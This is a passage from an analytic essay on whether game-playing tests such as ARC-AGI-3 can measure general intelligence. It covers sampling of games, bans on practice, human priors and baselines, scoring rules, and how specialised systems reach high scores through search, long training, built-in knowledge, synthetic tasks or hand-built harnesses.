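Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes a related approach and uses a language model as the reference machine. A pattern counts as simple if the model can reproduce it from a few ordinary words. For example, a language model can list the kings and queens of England from the phrase "the kings and queens of England", whereas a bare computer would need the whole list. In a trial, 12 AI models did worse on items that this method rated as more complex, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The items were sequences to continue, not games, but the result suggests that complexity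 relative to human culture is a usable scale. Such a scale gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of favouring no species or culture, which is reasonable if the question is whether an AI has reached human level.

### Games that people make for people

Ying and colleagues go further and weight each game by how likely people would be to create and spread it. Their target is the "Multiverse of Human Games", which contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy. A game that nobody would want to play gets almost no weight, however short its description. They argue that such games would carry most of the weight under a universal distribution like Legg and Hutter's.

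This is a better starting point for a claim about human-level AI. It concentrates on activities that people take part in, and human results are easy to obtain because people can play the games.

Ying and colleagues argue that games prepare people for life. They base this partly on evidence that play is a basic way of learning in many species, and on studies that associate playing games with better spatial reasoning and control of attention. But these associations don't show which abilities games leave out.

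The argument is also weaker for commercial games than for play in general. Young animals that play at fighting may well be preparing for real fights. A studio that sells a puzzle game wants people to enjoy it and keep playing, so any preparation for life is mostly a side effect. Popularity is also an uncertain guide to what a game trains, since slot machines are popular but teach players little.

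Commercial video games also have to work through a screen and some kind of controller, and they usually give players clear feedback. Schaul and colleagues list some of these features as advantages for testing AI, noting that games tend to have a natural score and a smooth learning curve on which even weak players make progress. But these features also help the player. Someone who runs a small firm or cares for a sick relative has no score and may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. An agent that depends on frequent feedback could do well at most commercial games and still handle such work badly.

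Ying and colleagues made this bias stronger by the way they selected games for AI GameStore, their first sample of human games. They took the top 100 games in five App Store categories in 15 countries, which gave 7,500 entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each remaining game was suitable, based partly on whether it had a measurable outcome and could be reproduced in simple web code. This left 100 games, about one in 80 of the original entries.

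The researchers rebuilt these games for keyboard control only and required a score that rises as the player makes progress. There are good practical reasons for these filters, but together they favour quick enjoyment and clear feedback, which are two of the main ways games differ from the rest of life. No one can sample at random from the whole Multiverse either, because most of its games do not exist yet.

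### What a representative sample would represent

A sample of games can only represent a particular population, so the organisers have to specify which one. They could count every game on sale equally, or weight each game by the hours people spend playing it. A card game with a hundred million players and a war game with fifty would have equal weight under the first scheme and very different weights under the second. The organisers could also start from a list of human abilities and choose the same number of games for each. All of these schemes are defensible, but an agent might pass under one and fail under another.

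Filtering games for practical reasons can unintentionally change how much each type counts. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, a language model wrote 1,000 games, and 126 survived checks for problems such as bugs, endless matches and excessive demands on computing power. Number games rose from 20.3 to 36.7 percent of the collection, while combat games fell from 31.1 to 9.4 percent. The researchers think this is probably because number games are easier to implement. Suppose an agent wins 80 percent of its number games, 20 percent of its combat games and half of everything else. Its average would be about 47 percent on the original mix and 58 percent on the filtered one.

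If a program passes all of 100 games drawn at random from a well-defined population, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that it would pass at least 97 percent of the games in that population. But the remaining 3 percent might include every game that needs a particular ability. If one game in 100 involves negotiation, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including no negotiation games. The organisers of Lehman and Miikkulainen's test could avoid this by sorting the games by ability before the draw.

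Adding more games does not help if they all come from one genre. A thousand platform games would give a very good estimate of how well an agent plays platform games, but no estimate of how well it would bargain or bluff. Dominitz and Manski call such difficulties identification problems, which do not diminish as the sample grows. One of their examples is a survey that many people refuse to answer. Contacting more people does not solve the problem if the same share refuse, because the researchers still know nothing about those who refuse.

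If a games test leaves out some genres, the only remedies are to add games from those genres or to assume that the agent would play them about as well as the ones it was tested on. That assumption would have been badly wrong for Deep Blue, which could play only chess.

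## How a test rules out practice and compares machines with people

Even a well-chosen set of games is poor evidence of general ability if the program has practised all of them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the extreme example of a program that is only a lookup table. It stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data, the table could play any video game well, although it can barely generalise.

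OpenAI Five, a less extreme case, beat top players of the battle game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, but Deep Blue did not need that ability to play well.

Chollet turns the idea of intelligence as efficient learning into a formula, which averages over a range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

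skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level the system reaches, weighted by how much people value the task.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contained when it started.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system received while learning, on the same scale. If a slow learner has to see something ten times, all ten count.
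- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that does not follow from the starting system and the best solution to the practice situations. It is zero if the test only repeats the practice.

Suppose two programs reach the same level at the studio's puzzle game from the first section, with the same generalisation difficulty and a fifth of the solution built in. One needs 0.8 units of experience, while the other needs 3.8 because it keeps having to relearn things. Adding the built-in 0.2 to each makes the bottom of the fraction 1 for the fast learner and 4 for the slow one, so the fast learner gets four times the credit. If the developers had seen the puzzle and built in the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty would be zero and the program would get no credit, however well it played.

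Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. In practice, Chollet advises comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and making the test "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

### Practice on the game, on similar games and on any game

A ban on practice could cover only the game in the test, all games of that kind, or games altogether.

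Organisers can prevent practice on the test game by using an unseen one. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that are new to both the program and its developers.

Practice on similar games is much harder to prevent. Developers who know a test's format can generate thousands of similar tasks and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that this happened with its first two ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on their successor, gives some evidence. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, but weaker evidence of training on similar tasks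 generated for practice, and the Foundation allows that any such training may have been incidental.

A test can also allow some practice and measure what the program still has to learn. Chollet suggests letting developers train an AI on a known game, then testing it on variants that an independent arbiter has kept secret. The variants would have new gameplay, since new levels of the same game would be too easy. An AI trained on Dota 2, for example, might have to learn a rival game of the same genre. Its score would depend on how much experience it needed to reach a set standard. The test only works if the developers don't secretly train on the rival game.

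A ban on all earlier experience of games would disqualify almost every adult and any language model trained on reviews, rule books and walkthroughs. So a practice-free test can't require players to rely only on what they learn during it. Organisers try to exclude preparation for the test while allowing what players already know about the world, but the two are not always easy to tell apart.

### What people already know about a new game

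People already know a lot that helps them play a game they have never seen. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept its underlying structure and the shortest route to the door the same.

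For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online who had not played any of the others. They asked the players to finish as quickly as possible but did not explain the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
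| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | about 20 | about 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players of the original had inferred the goal from knowing what keys and doors are for.

The figure of 20 minutes probably understates how hard the last version was, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Those players could still rely on normal gravity and normal arrow keys. In separate versions that changed only the direction of gravity or only the controls, the average time rose to about three minutes.

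Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish it, or 6,500 when its textures no longer showed what things were. The program needed about 4 million either way. Removing those cues roughly doubled the number of inputs people needed, but the program still needed about 600 times as many. The players still had much of their other knowledge, including the idea that a distinct object is worth investigating, so the rest of the gap should not be attributed to faster learning.

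Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

A person's first hour with a game reflects a lifetime of earlier learning as well as what they learn in that hour. The 2018 program started with almost none of that earlier knowledge, so the comparison was unfair to it. A current language model has already learned what keys are for, and its training text may describe more games than any person has played.

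Chollet proposes using tasks that need only "Core Knowledge", a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. For example, people expect objects to hold together and persist, and some things to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of number and geometry. A test based on these assumptions should give neither people nor machines much of a head start, although Chollet concedes that the list of innate assumptions is unsettled.

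### What each test gives the player

Game-playing tests also differ in what players learn at the start. The Stanford-led competition supplies the formal rules only when the contest begins. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition*, entrants would know beforehand only how the organisers had classified the games, for instance by number of players.

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, hides the rules from programs but gives them other help. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that a program receives the score, its own position and health, and the position and general category of every object. In the "planning" contests it also gets a forward model. The program has 40 milliseconds to choose each move, and the organisers disqualify it if it takes more than 50. They write new games for every contest, because a game is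 no longer unseen once it has been used.

A separate "learning" contest gives programs no forward model. In 2017, programs had five minutes to practise three levels of each unseen game, and the organisers scored them on two other levels. In 2018, the organisers published the three games and two levels of each, let developers train for as long as they liked, and kept only the other three levels of each game secret. The 2018 contest therefore tested programs on new levels of known games rather than on new games.

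Practice on some levels could be of little help on others. In the first game, one of the organisers' sample programs scored 61.5 on a secret level that closely resembled a practice level, but only −1 and 0.3 on the other two secret levels.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a collection of Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. A program receives the score and the picture on the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The researchers adjusted their programs on five games and tested them on 50 others, which kept them from tailoring the programs to the test games. But each program played every test game 5,000 times before its score counted. At up to five minutes a time, that is as much as 17 days of continuous play per game.

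Bellemare and colleagues compared their programs with one beginner, who had never used the console and whose score was averaged over five plays. In the shooting game Zaxxon, the beginner scored 820 and the best learning program 3,365. They did not present the beginner as an accurate human standard, and the scores don't measure who learns faster. They also tried search programs that used the game software itself to simulate the results of possible moves. The better of these scored 22,610 at Zaxxon without practice, taking about 15 seconds per move.

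ARC-AGI-3 gives the player much less. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The AI gets the same prompt that human testers got, which says only that the player is playing a game and should try to win. Both also know which actions are available, but they have to work out everything else, including what winning looks like, by playing.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

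An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a simple tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers tried to restrict the games to Core Knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes the cues about meaning that helped Dubey and colleagues' players, but keeps distinct objects, which seem to matter even more. People who have played video games may still have some advantage, since they know that games have levels and that every key is worth trying.

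The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they compared the lengths of programs that solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is at most half as long as two separate programs joined.

This rule is less strict than it sounds. Suppose the shortest program that solves one game has 300 lines and the shortest that solves another has 500. The rule would flag the pair only if a program of 400 lines or fewer solved both, which is impossible because the second game alone takes at least 500. When the separate programs are as short as possible, the rule can flag two games only if both programs are the same length and a single program of that length solves both games. Real programs are usually longer than they need to be, so the check may catch some near-copies, but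 games that share most of their logic could still pass.

Other checks make it hard to win by luck. Under the designers' standard, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier, and random play solves the first level of ls20, a public game, once in 355 attempts. A program can still search systematically, which is one reason the score depends on the number of moves.

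The full set contains 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. The last 55 are for the Foundation's prize competition, and very few people have access to them. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so training on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier ARC tests.

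The Foundation leaves results on the public games off its official leaderboard and tries to discount any system built or trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3. It can judge the software around a model fairly well, but it can't inspect everything in a company's training data. ARC-AGI-3 therefore protects well against practice on the test games, but its protection against practice on similar games depends partly on what companies choose to do.

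### The people behind the human baseline

The ban on practice also applies to the human testers. During an earlier trial, ARC Prize collected results from people playing online, but decided not to base scores on those results because some people might have played anonymously before logging in. It therefore paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games.

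Each person had 90 minutes and tried about nine games, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each. They received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level without help, and it excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

The launch announcement's statement that "Humans score 100%" means only that some people could finish each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, in which people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. People probably finished a smaller share of their attempts at the private games, which are harder.

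An AI that finishes every game has therefore done better than a typical tester. The launch comparison of "100%" for people with less than 1 percent for AI also exaggerated the gap, though the real gap was still very large.

### The scoring formula

For each level an AI completes, the score compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules:

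level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions heavily penalizes inefficiency. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero.

The score for a game is a weighted average across its levels, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI has completed. The overall result is the average of the game scores.

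Here is an example with five levels. (Real games have at least six.)

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the AI gets 5.5/15, or about 37 percent. Completing the first four levels limits its score to 10/15, or 67 percent, but it scored below that limit anyway. A simple count of completed levels would have given it 80 percent. A person who completed the first three levels at the baseline and then got stuck would score 40 percent.

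Older descriptions of the test give different rules because the Foundation changed the baseline and the maximum score in April 2026, a month after launch. The Decoder reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the maximum score on a level was 100 percent. The Foundation found that one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably low baseline, and that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still could not score 100 percent. The baseline is now the median player on each level, and the maximum is 115 percent.

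The change can greatly raise an AI's score on a single level. If the second-best player took 7 actions and the median player took 10, an AI that took 14 would have scored 25 percent under the old rule and would score 51 percent now. But ARC Prize found that overall scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also conflicts with the paper's text. The equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132 percent, but the text gives the maximum as 115 percent, as do the current rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes a system built for the benchmark, also uses 115 percent.

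The "median player" is the median only among people who completed the level. With an even number of finishers, the Foundation takes the slower of the middle two. Only two of the 12 people who tried sp80 completed its last level, so the baseline there is the slower of those two, who was also the second-best of all 12. On the hardest levels, the new rule can therefore give the same baseline as the old one.

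The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objects to this selection and calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its measure to get a striking result. The complaint about selection is fair, since the Foundation could easily publish the average score of all the testers, including those who got stuck, next to the baseline. But the accusation of p-hacking goes too far, because the Foundation published its rules and the replays for the public games, and no reasonable human baseline would have brought the AI scores at launch close to human level.

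momom2 also complains that the score hardly measures superhuman play, which is right. An AI reaches the maximum for a level by using about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, and gains nothing more by using half as many. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reached the maximum on 62 percent of the levels it completed. This is a minor problem if the aim is to find out whether an AI has reached human level, but the score can't show how far beyond it an AI has gone.

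Extra credit on some levels can also make up for poor play on others. If an AI gets 1.15 on levels 2 to 5 of the example and 0.25 on level 1, its weighted average is 109 percent, which is capped at 100. An AI can therefore score 100 percent while falling below the median on a level, although ARC Prize says that score means matching or beating the median on every level.

To save money, the Foundation stops an AI that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The levels come in order, so the AI also loses the chance to play the rest. The Foundation argues that the cut-off barely affects scores, since such a slow player would get at most 4 percent for that level anyway, but losing the later levels can lower the score far more. Suppose an AI needs 60 actions for the first of five levels, where the baseline is 10, and would then match the baseline on the other four. It would score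 about 94 percent without the cut-off and zero with it. Few agents are likely to be so slow at first and so efficient afterwards, but the rule penalises those that explore thoroughly at the start.

### What the score leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. An AI can reason for an hour before it presses a key, or write its own simulator and try thousands of moves in it, without lowering its score. The testers had at most 30 minutes per game and no scratch pad or code interpreter. They also earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing for saving moves, which gave them a reason to try things quickly instead of stopping to think. An AI may therefore use fewer actions than the baseline because it plans more before each move, not because it learns faster.

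The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defends the action count as a single measure that covers data, time, computing power and risk. The count works reasonably well for data and risk, since each move reveals something about the game and might end it. It is a poor measure of computing power, because an AI can often use fewer moves by doing more computation. Chollet's 2019 definition also left out computing power, time and energy, though he noted that other researchers might want to add them.

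The Foundation publishes the cost of each run next to the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run on the semi-private games in September 2026 scored 99.9 percent and cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester was paid about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that this fee mostly pays for a person's time and willingness to take part, and that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses in a session would cost less than a cent. Neither comparison has much to do with intelligence, but the cost matters to anyone deciding whether to use an AI instead of a person.

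The games also leave out some of what makes ordinary video games difficult. Because nothing moves until the player does, an AI could get a perfect score and still be too slow for Pac-Man. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so players never have to judge odds. Every game has a fixed goal for them to find.

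## How specialised systems pass tests meant for general ones

Programs with little ability outside games, or outside one kind of puzzle, have scored well on tests designed to measure general intelligence. They have done this by searching with a simulator that the organisers supplied, practising far longer than any person could, starting with knowledge that suits the games, training on huge numbers of similar tasks, or relying on software that people designed around the model. Many systems combine two or more of these methods.

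### Search with a supplied simulator

The Stanford-led competition supplies formal rules, which a program can use to build a forward model and simulate as many games as time allows. CadiaPlayer won its three titles this way, using Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat dates the method to 2006 and credits it with a strong increase in the playing strength of Go programs.

The basic Monte Carlo method, random games from each possible first move, wastes most of its effort on bad moves. Tree search keeps a record of the positions it has tried and uses the record to decide where to look next. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

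1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already tried, choosing at each point the one that looks most worth another try.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it makes that move and adds the new position to its record.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path it took.

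In the first step, the program usually picks the move with the highest value of

average result + C × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is how often the program has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move from there, and C is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The square root is large for moves that the program has rarely tried, so it keeps checking them.

Suppose C is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times and won 48 of those games, and it has tried move B 20 times and won 10. A has the higher average (0.60 against 0.50), but B has the higher total (0.98 against 0.84), so the program tries B again. If B loses five times in a row, its total falls to about 0.83 and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

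None of these steps depends on what the game is about, so the same program can play a chess variant and a game about stacking blocks without any change. The method is general in that sense, but it can't start without the rules. Given only a screen and a controller, as a newcomer to the studio's puzzle would be, CadiaPlayer could not have simulated a single move. Even with the rules, it would struggle in a game where random play almost never reaches a win, such as a maze with a distant exit, because nearly all its simulated games would end the same way and the results wouldn't help it choose a move.

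### Practising for years

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. A neural network took the last few frames as input and estimated, for each joystick action, how many points the program would score from then on.

The program trained the network by comparing each estimate with what happened next. Suppose the network's estimate for firing was 10 points, firing earned 1 point, and the highest estimate for any action in the next situation was 12. With future points discounted by 1 percent per step, a better estimate for firing would have been 1 + 0.99 × 12, or about 12.9, so the program raised the estimate slightly. After enough of these corrections, choosing the action with the highest estimate became a good way to play.

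DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of 49 games. It had about 38 days of playing time on each game, more than 400 times as long as the tester's roughly two hours of practice. Using the same learning method for every game was a real advance, but DQN started from scratch each time. This produced 49 separate specialised networks, and the one that had learned Breakout could not play Pong.

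Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learned when to explore and when to go for points. According to a later DeepMind paper, this took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The method in that later paper needed about 200 times fewer frames, which is still around two and a half months of play.

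Agent57 beat the human score on 57 different games, but the amount it practised removes most of the reason to infer broad ability from those scores.

A program can also score through long practice without any skill at reading the screen. In the original Atari collection, the same actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2018 paper by Marlos Machado and colleagues, showed that a program could exploit this by storing sequences of actions that had worked and replaying them. Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the game ignore the player's new input a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. A memorised sequence of 100 inputs, each different from the one before, then has about one chance in three trillion of going through unaltered.

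ARC-AGI-3's games are as predictable as the original Atari ones, so replaying recorded moves also works on any game that a player has seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. The paper calls this "task-specific overfitting", a term that covers any system whose designers knew the public games and then tested it on those same games. The replay program is an extreme case, since it would score nothing on a game that nobody had recorded.

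### Starting with the right knowledge

A system can also learn a new game quickly because its designers have already given it most of what there is to know about such games. The best example is EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described in 2021 and tested on 90 simple Atari-style video games. It learned new games within minutes, about as efficiently as people did, and performed well on new levels.

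EMPA assumes that a game consists of several types of object, each with a way of moving and a set of effects when it touches something else. It begins with many possible rules for each type and discards those that its observations contradict. To learn faster, it seeks contact with objects whose rules are still uncertain. Once it has a good set of rules, it uses them as a simulator and plans its moves by search. Unlike CadiaPlayer, it has to build its own simulator.

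However, EMPA was given the kinds of rules to look for. Suppose a game has five types of object, and only ten things can happen when the player's figure touches one of them. A program given the list of ten can find all five effects with five touches, while a program without it would first have to generate the possibilities. EMPA was also given the objects directly, so it did not have to pick them out of a picture.

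This case is harder to dismiss than the Atari ones, because EMPA did learn efficiently from what it had, and people also start with knowledge. They expect the world to contain objects that move and collide, and Dubey and colleagues showed that they play badly when a game hides this. But a person's knowledge of objects is as useful in a kitchen as in a game, while EMPA's starting knowledge covered only one style of video game. A system can therefore learn efficiently within a family of tasks and still be unable to learn anything outside it.

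The puzzles of the ARC series show the same thing on a smaller scale. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of basic grid operations that people had written until one reproduced the examples.

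A program of this type still does fairly well on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a solver with no neural network. It looks for the shortest program that fits the examples, using hand-written detectors for things like shapes and symmetries. It solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles at about 30 seconds of processor time each. They compare this with the top private scores of 2025, which is a little generous to their solver because developers can look at the public puzzles. The result is still striking for a program that costs a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle and cannot discuss the puzzles it solves.

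### Training on the whole family of tasks

ARC's designers made every puzzle different so that memorising old ones would not help. This worked well for several years. But even without seeing the test puzzles, a developer can train a system on many that are nearly the same.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to get a specialised system to pass a test meant for general ones. A developer has a model write new puzzles in the test's format and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a new one from the test is likely to be close to one the model has already solved, so the model has less to work out on the spot, and perhaps nothing.

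The range of ideas in a puzzle format can be small enough for a specialised system to cover. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) built their first puzzle generator from 50 ways to pick out an object, 48 ways to change it, 27 ways to draw the result, and two definitions of when cells are connected. That makes 129,600 possible rules, more than any person will ever meet but not many for a computer.

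NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, trained its model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on synthetic puzzles. The model was tiny by commercial standards, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). According to ARC Prize (2025), it solved 24.03 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

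Something similar probably helped commercial models, as Gemini 3's use of the ARC colour code suggests. ARC Prize admitted it did not know precisely how much it had helped.

More synthetic puzzles do not always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh further trained the model that NVARC had released. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score on hidden tasks from 28.96 to 31.72 percent. When they added all 95,993 of their own synthetic puzzles to the real ones, the model scored 28.61 percent, slightly worse than at the start. None of their synthetic sets improved on training with the real puzzles alone.

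Nguyen and Trinh made their puzzles carefully, for example by rejecting any that one of 12 simple shortcut programs could solve, so poor quality is an unlikely explanation. A likelier one is that the synthetic puzzles differed too much from the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10 percent of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70 percent in the public evaluation set. NVARC's model had also seen so many puzzles already that it may have had little left to learn from another hundred thousand. So dense coverage works only when the generated tasks resemble the test, and a large number of training tasks does not by itself show that a high score came from them.

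*ARC-AGI-3* uses the term "domain-specific overfitting" for training on lookalike tasks and for any other preparation that helps with ARC-AGI-3 games in general but with nothing else. Unlike the replay program, a system prepared this way can handle games it has never seen if they are similar enough.

A specialised system can solve problems from a general test while being able to do little else, and the clearest examples are very small systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess at the answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It solved 45 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 8 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It can output only coloured grids, and it has no language and no knowledge of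 anything except these puzzles.

CompressARC, another small system in ARC Prize's account, is an exception to the pattern of heavy training. It has 76,000 parameters, which start at random values for each puzzle, and it adjusts them for about 20 minutes to find the most compact description of that puzzle. It solves about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Because it never practises on other puzzles, its success must come from the learning method and from what its designers built into the network's structure. It is among the narrowest entries in the series, even though it is also one of those that most strictly meet the condition of "no practice".

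In 2025, tiny models did much worse on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69 percent on the test's public leaderboard. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified when it published its 2025 results, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent. Opus 4.5 could also write software and explain a legal contract, so two systems can score almost the same on a reasoning test and still differ widely in their other abilities.

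### People's ideas in the harness

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Whoever writes the harness can put a good deal of their own understanding into it.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested how much this matters by hiring researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The researchers had access to only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from a team at Duke. On another game, bp35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

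The Foundation concludes that a purpose-built harness is not a valid way to measure progress towards AGI, because good results on games the designers have seen do not carry over to games they haven't. Its example doesn't quite support this, since neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the 97.1 percent was therefore a success on an unfamiliar game. The comparison shows that a harness can help enormously but unreliably. It also shows that Opus 4.6 already had much of the necessary ability, because a model that couldn't reason would not have got the same score with any harness.

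*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes in more detail what people can put into a harness. Its system, Sarbloh, runs hand-written code that finds the objects in each frame, works out which areas are enclosed or reachable, and detects symmetries. It also assigns each object a provisional role, such as the player's figure or the goal, and suggests the most efficient action for testing that role. Writing this code is close to supplying the model with some of the Core Knowledge that Chollet describes.

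On 23 games the developer had set aside, the code reconstructed the grid correctly every time, but its guesses about the roles of objects were right in only 6 to 50 percent of cases. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because geometry is the same in every game but each designer decides what a goal looks like.

Sarbloh's scores show a similar gap. It averaged 59.4 percent in one pass through the 25 public games but scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. Overfitting is one possible reason, but the hidden games are also harder, the two averages weight levels differently, and the program had about half as much time per game. Another competitor, whose entry came third in an interim contest in June, also found that results on the public games poorly predicted the official ranking.

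Scores on the public games make headlines and have become extremely high. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This is EMPA's strategy with a language model in place of the fixed vocabulary. The 99 percent somewhat overstates the system's performance, because they used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's harness raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, from 13.3 to 85.1 percent on the public games.

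But human insight about the games does not explain all of these gains. NVIDIA's team replaced 1,821 lines of role instructions and a 4,690-line program with a general-purpose framework and one 50-line skill. Most of what remained, such as memory and the ability to run code, would be useful for many other jobs. Tufa Labs, which won the June contest, told ARC Prize (2026) that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse, and that the gains came from better models and letting the model see images.

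OpenAI made this argument about the official test itself in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official setup, a model could carry forward only what it had written in its reply. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense its history when it got too long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the settings on.

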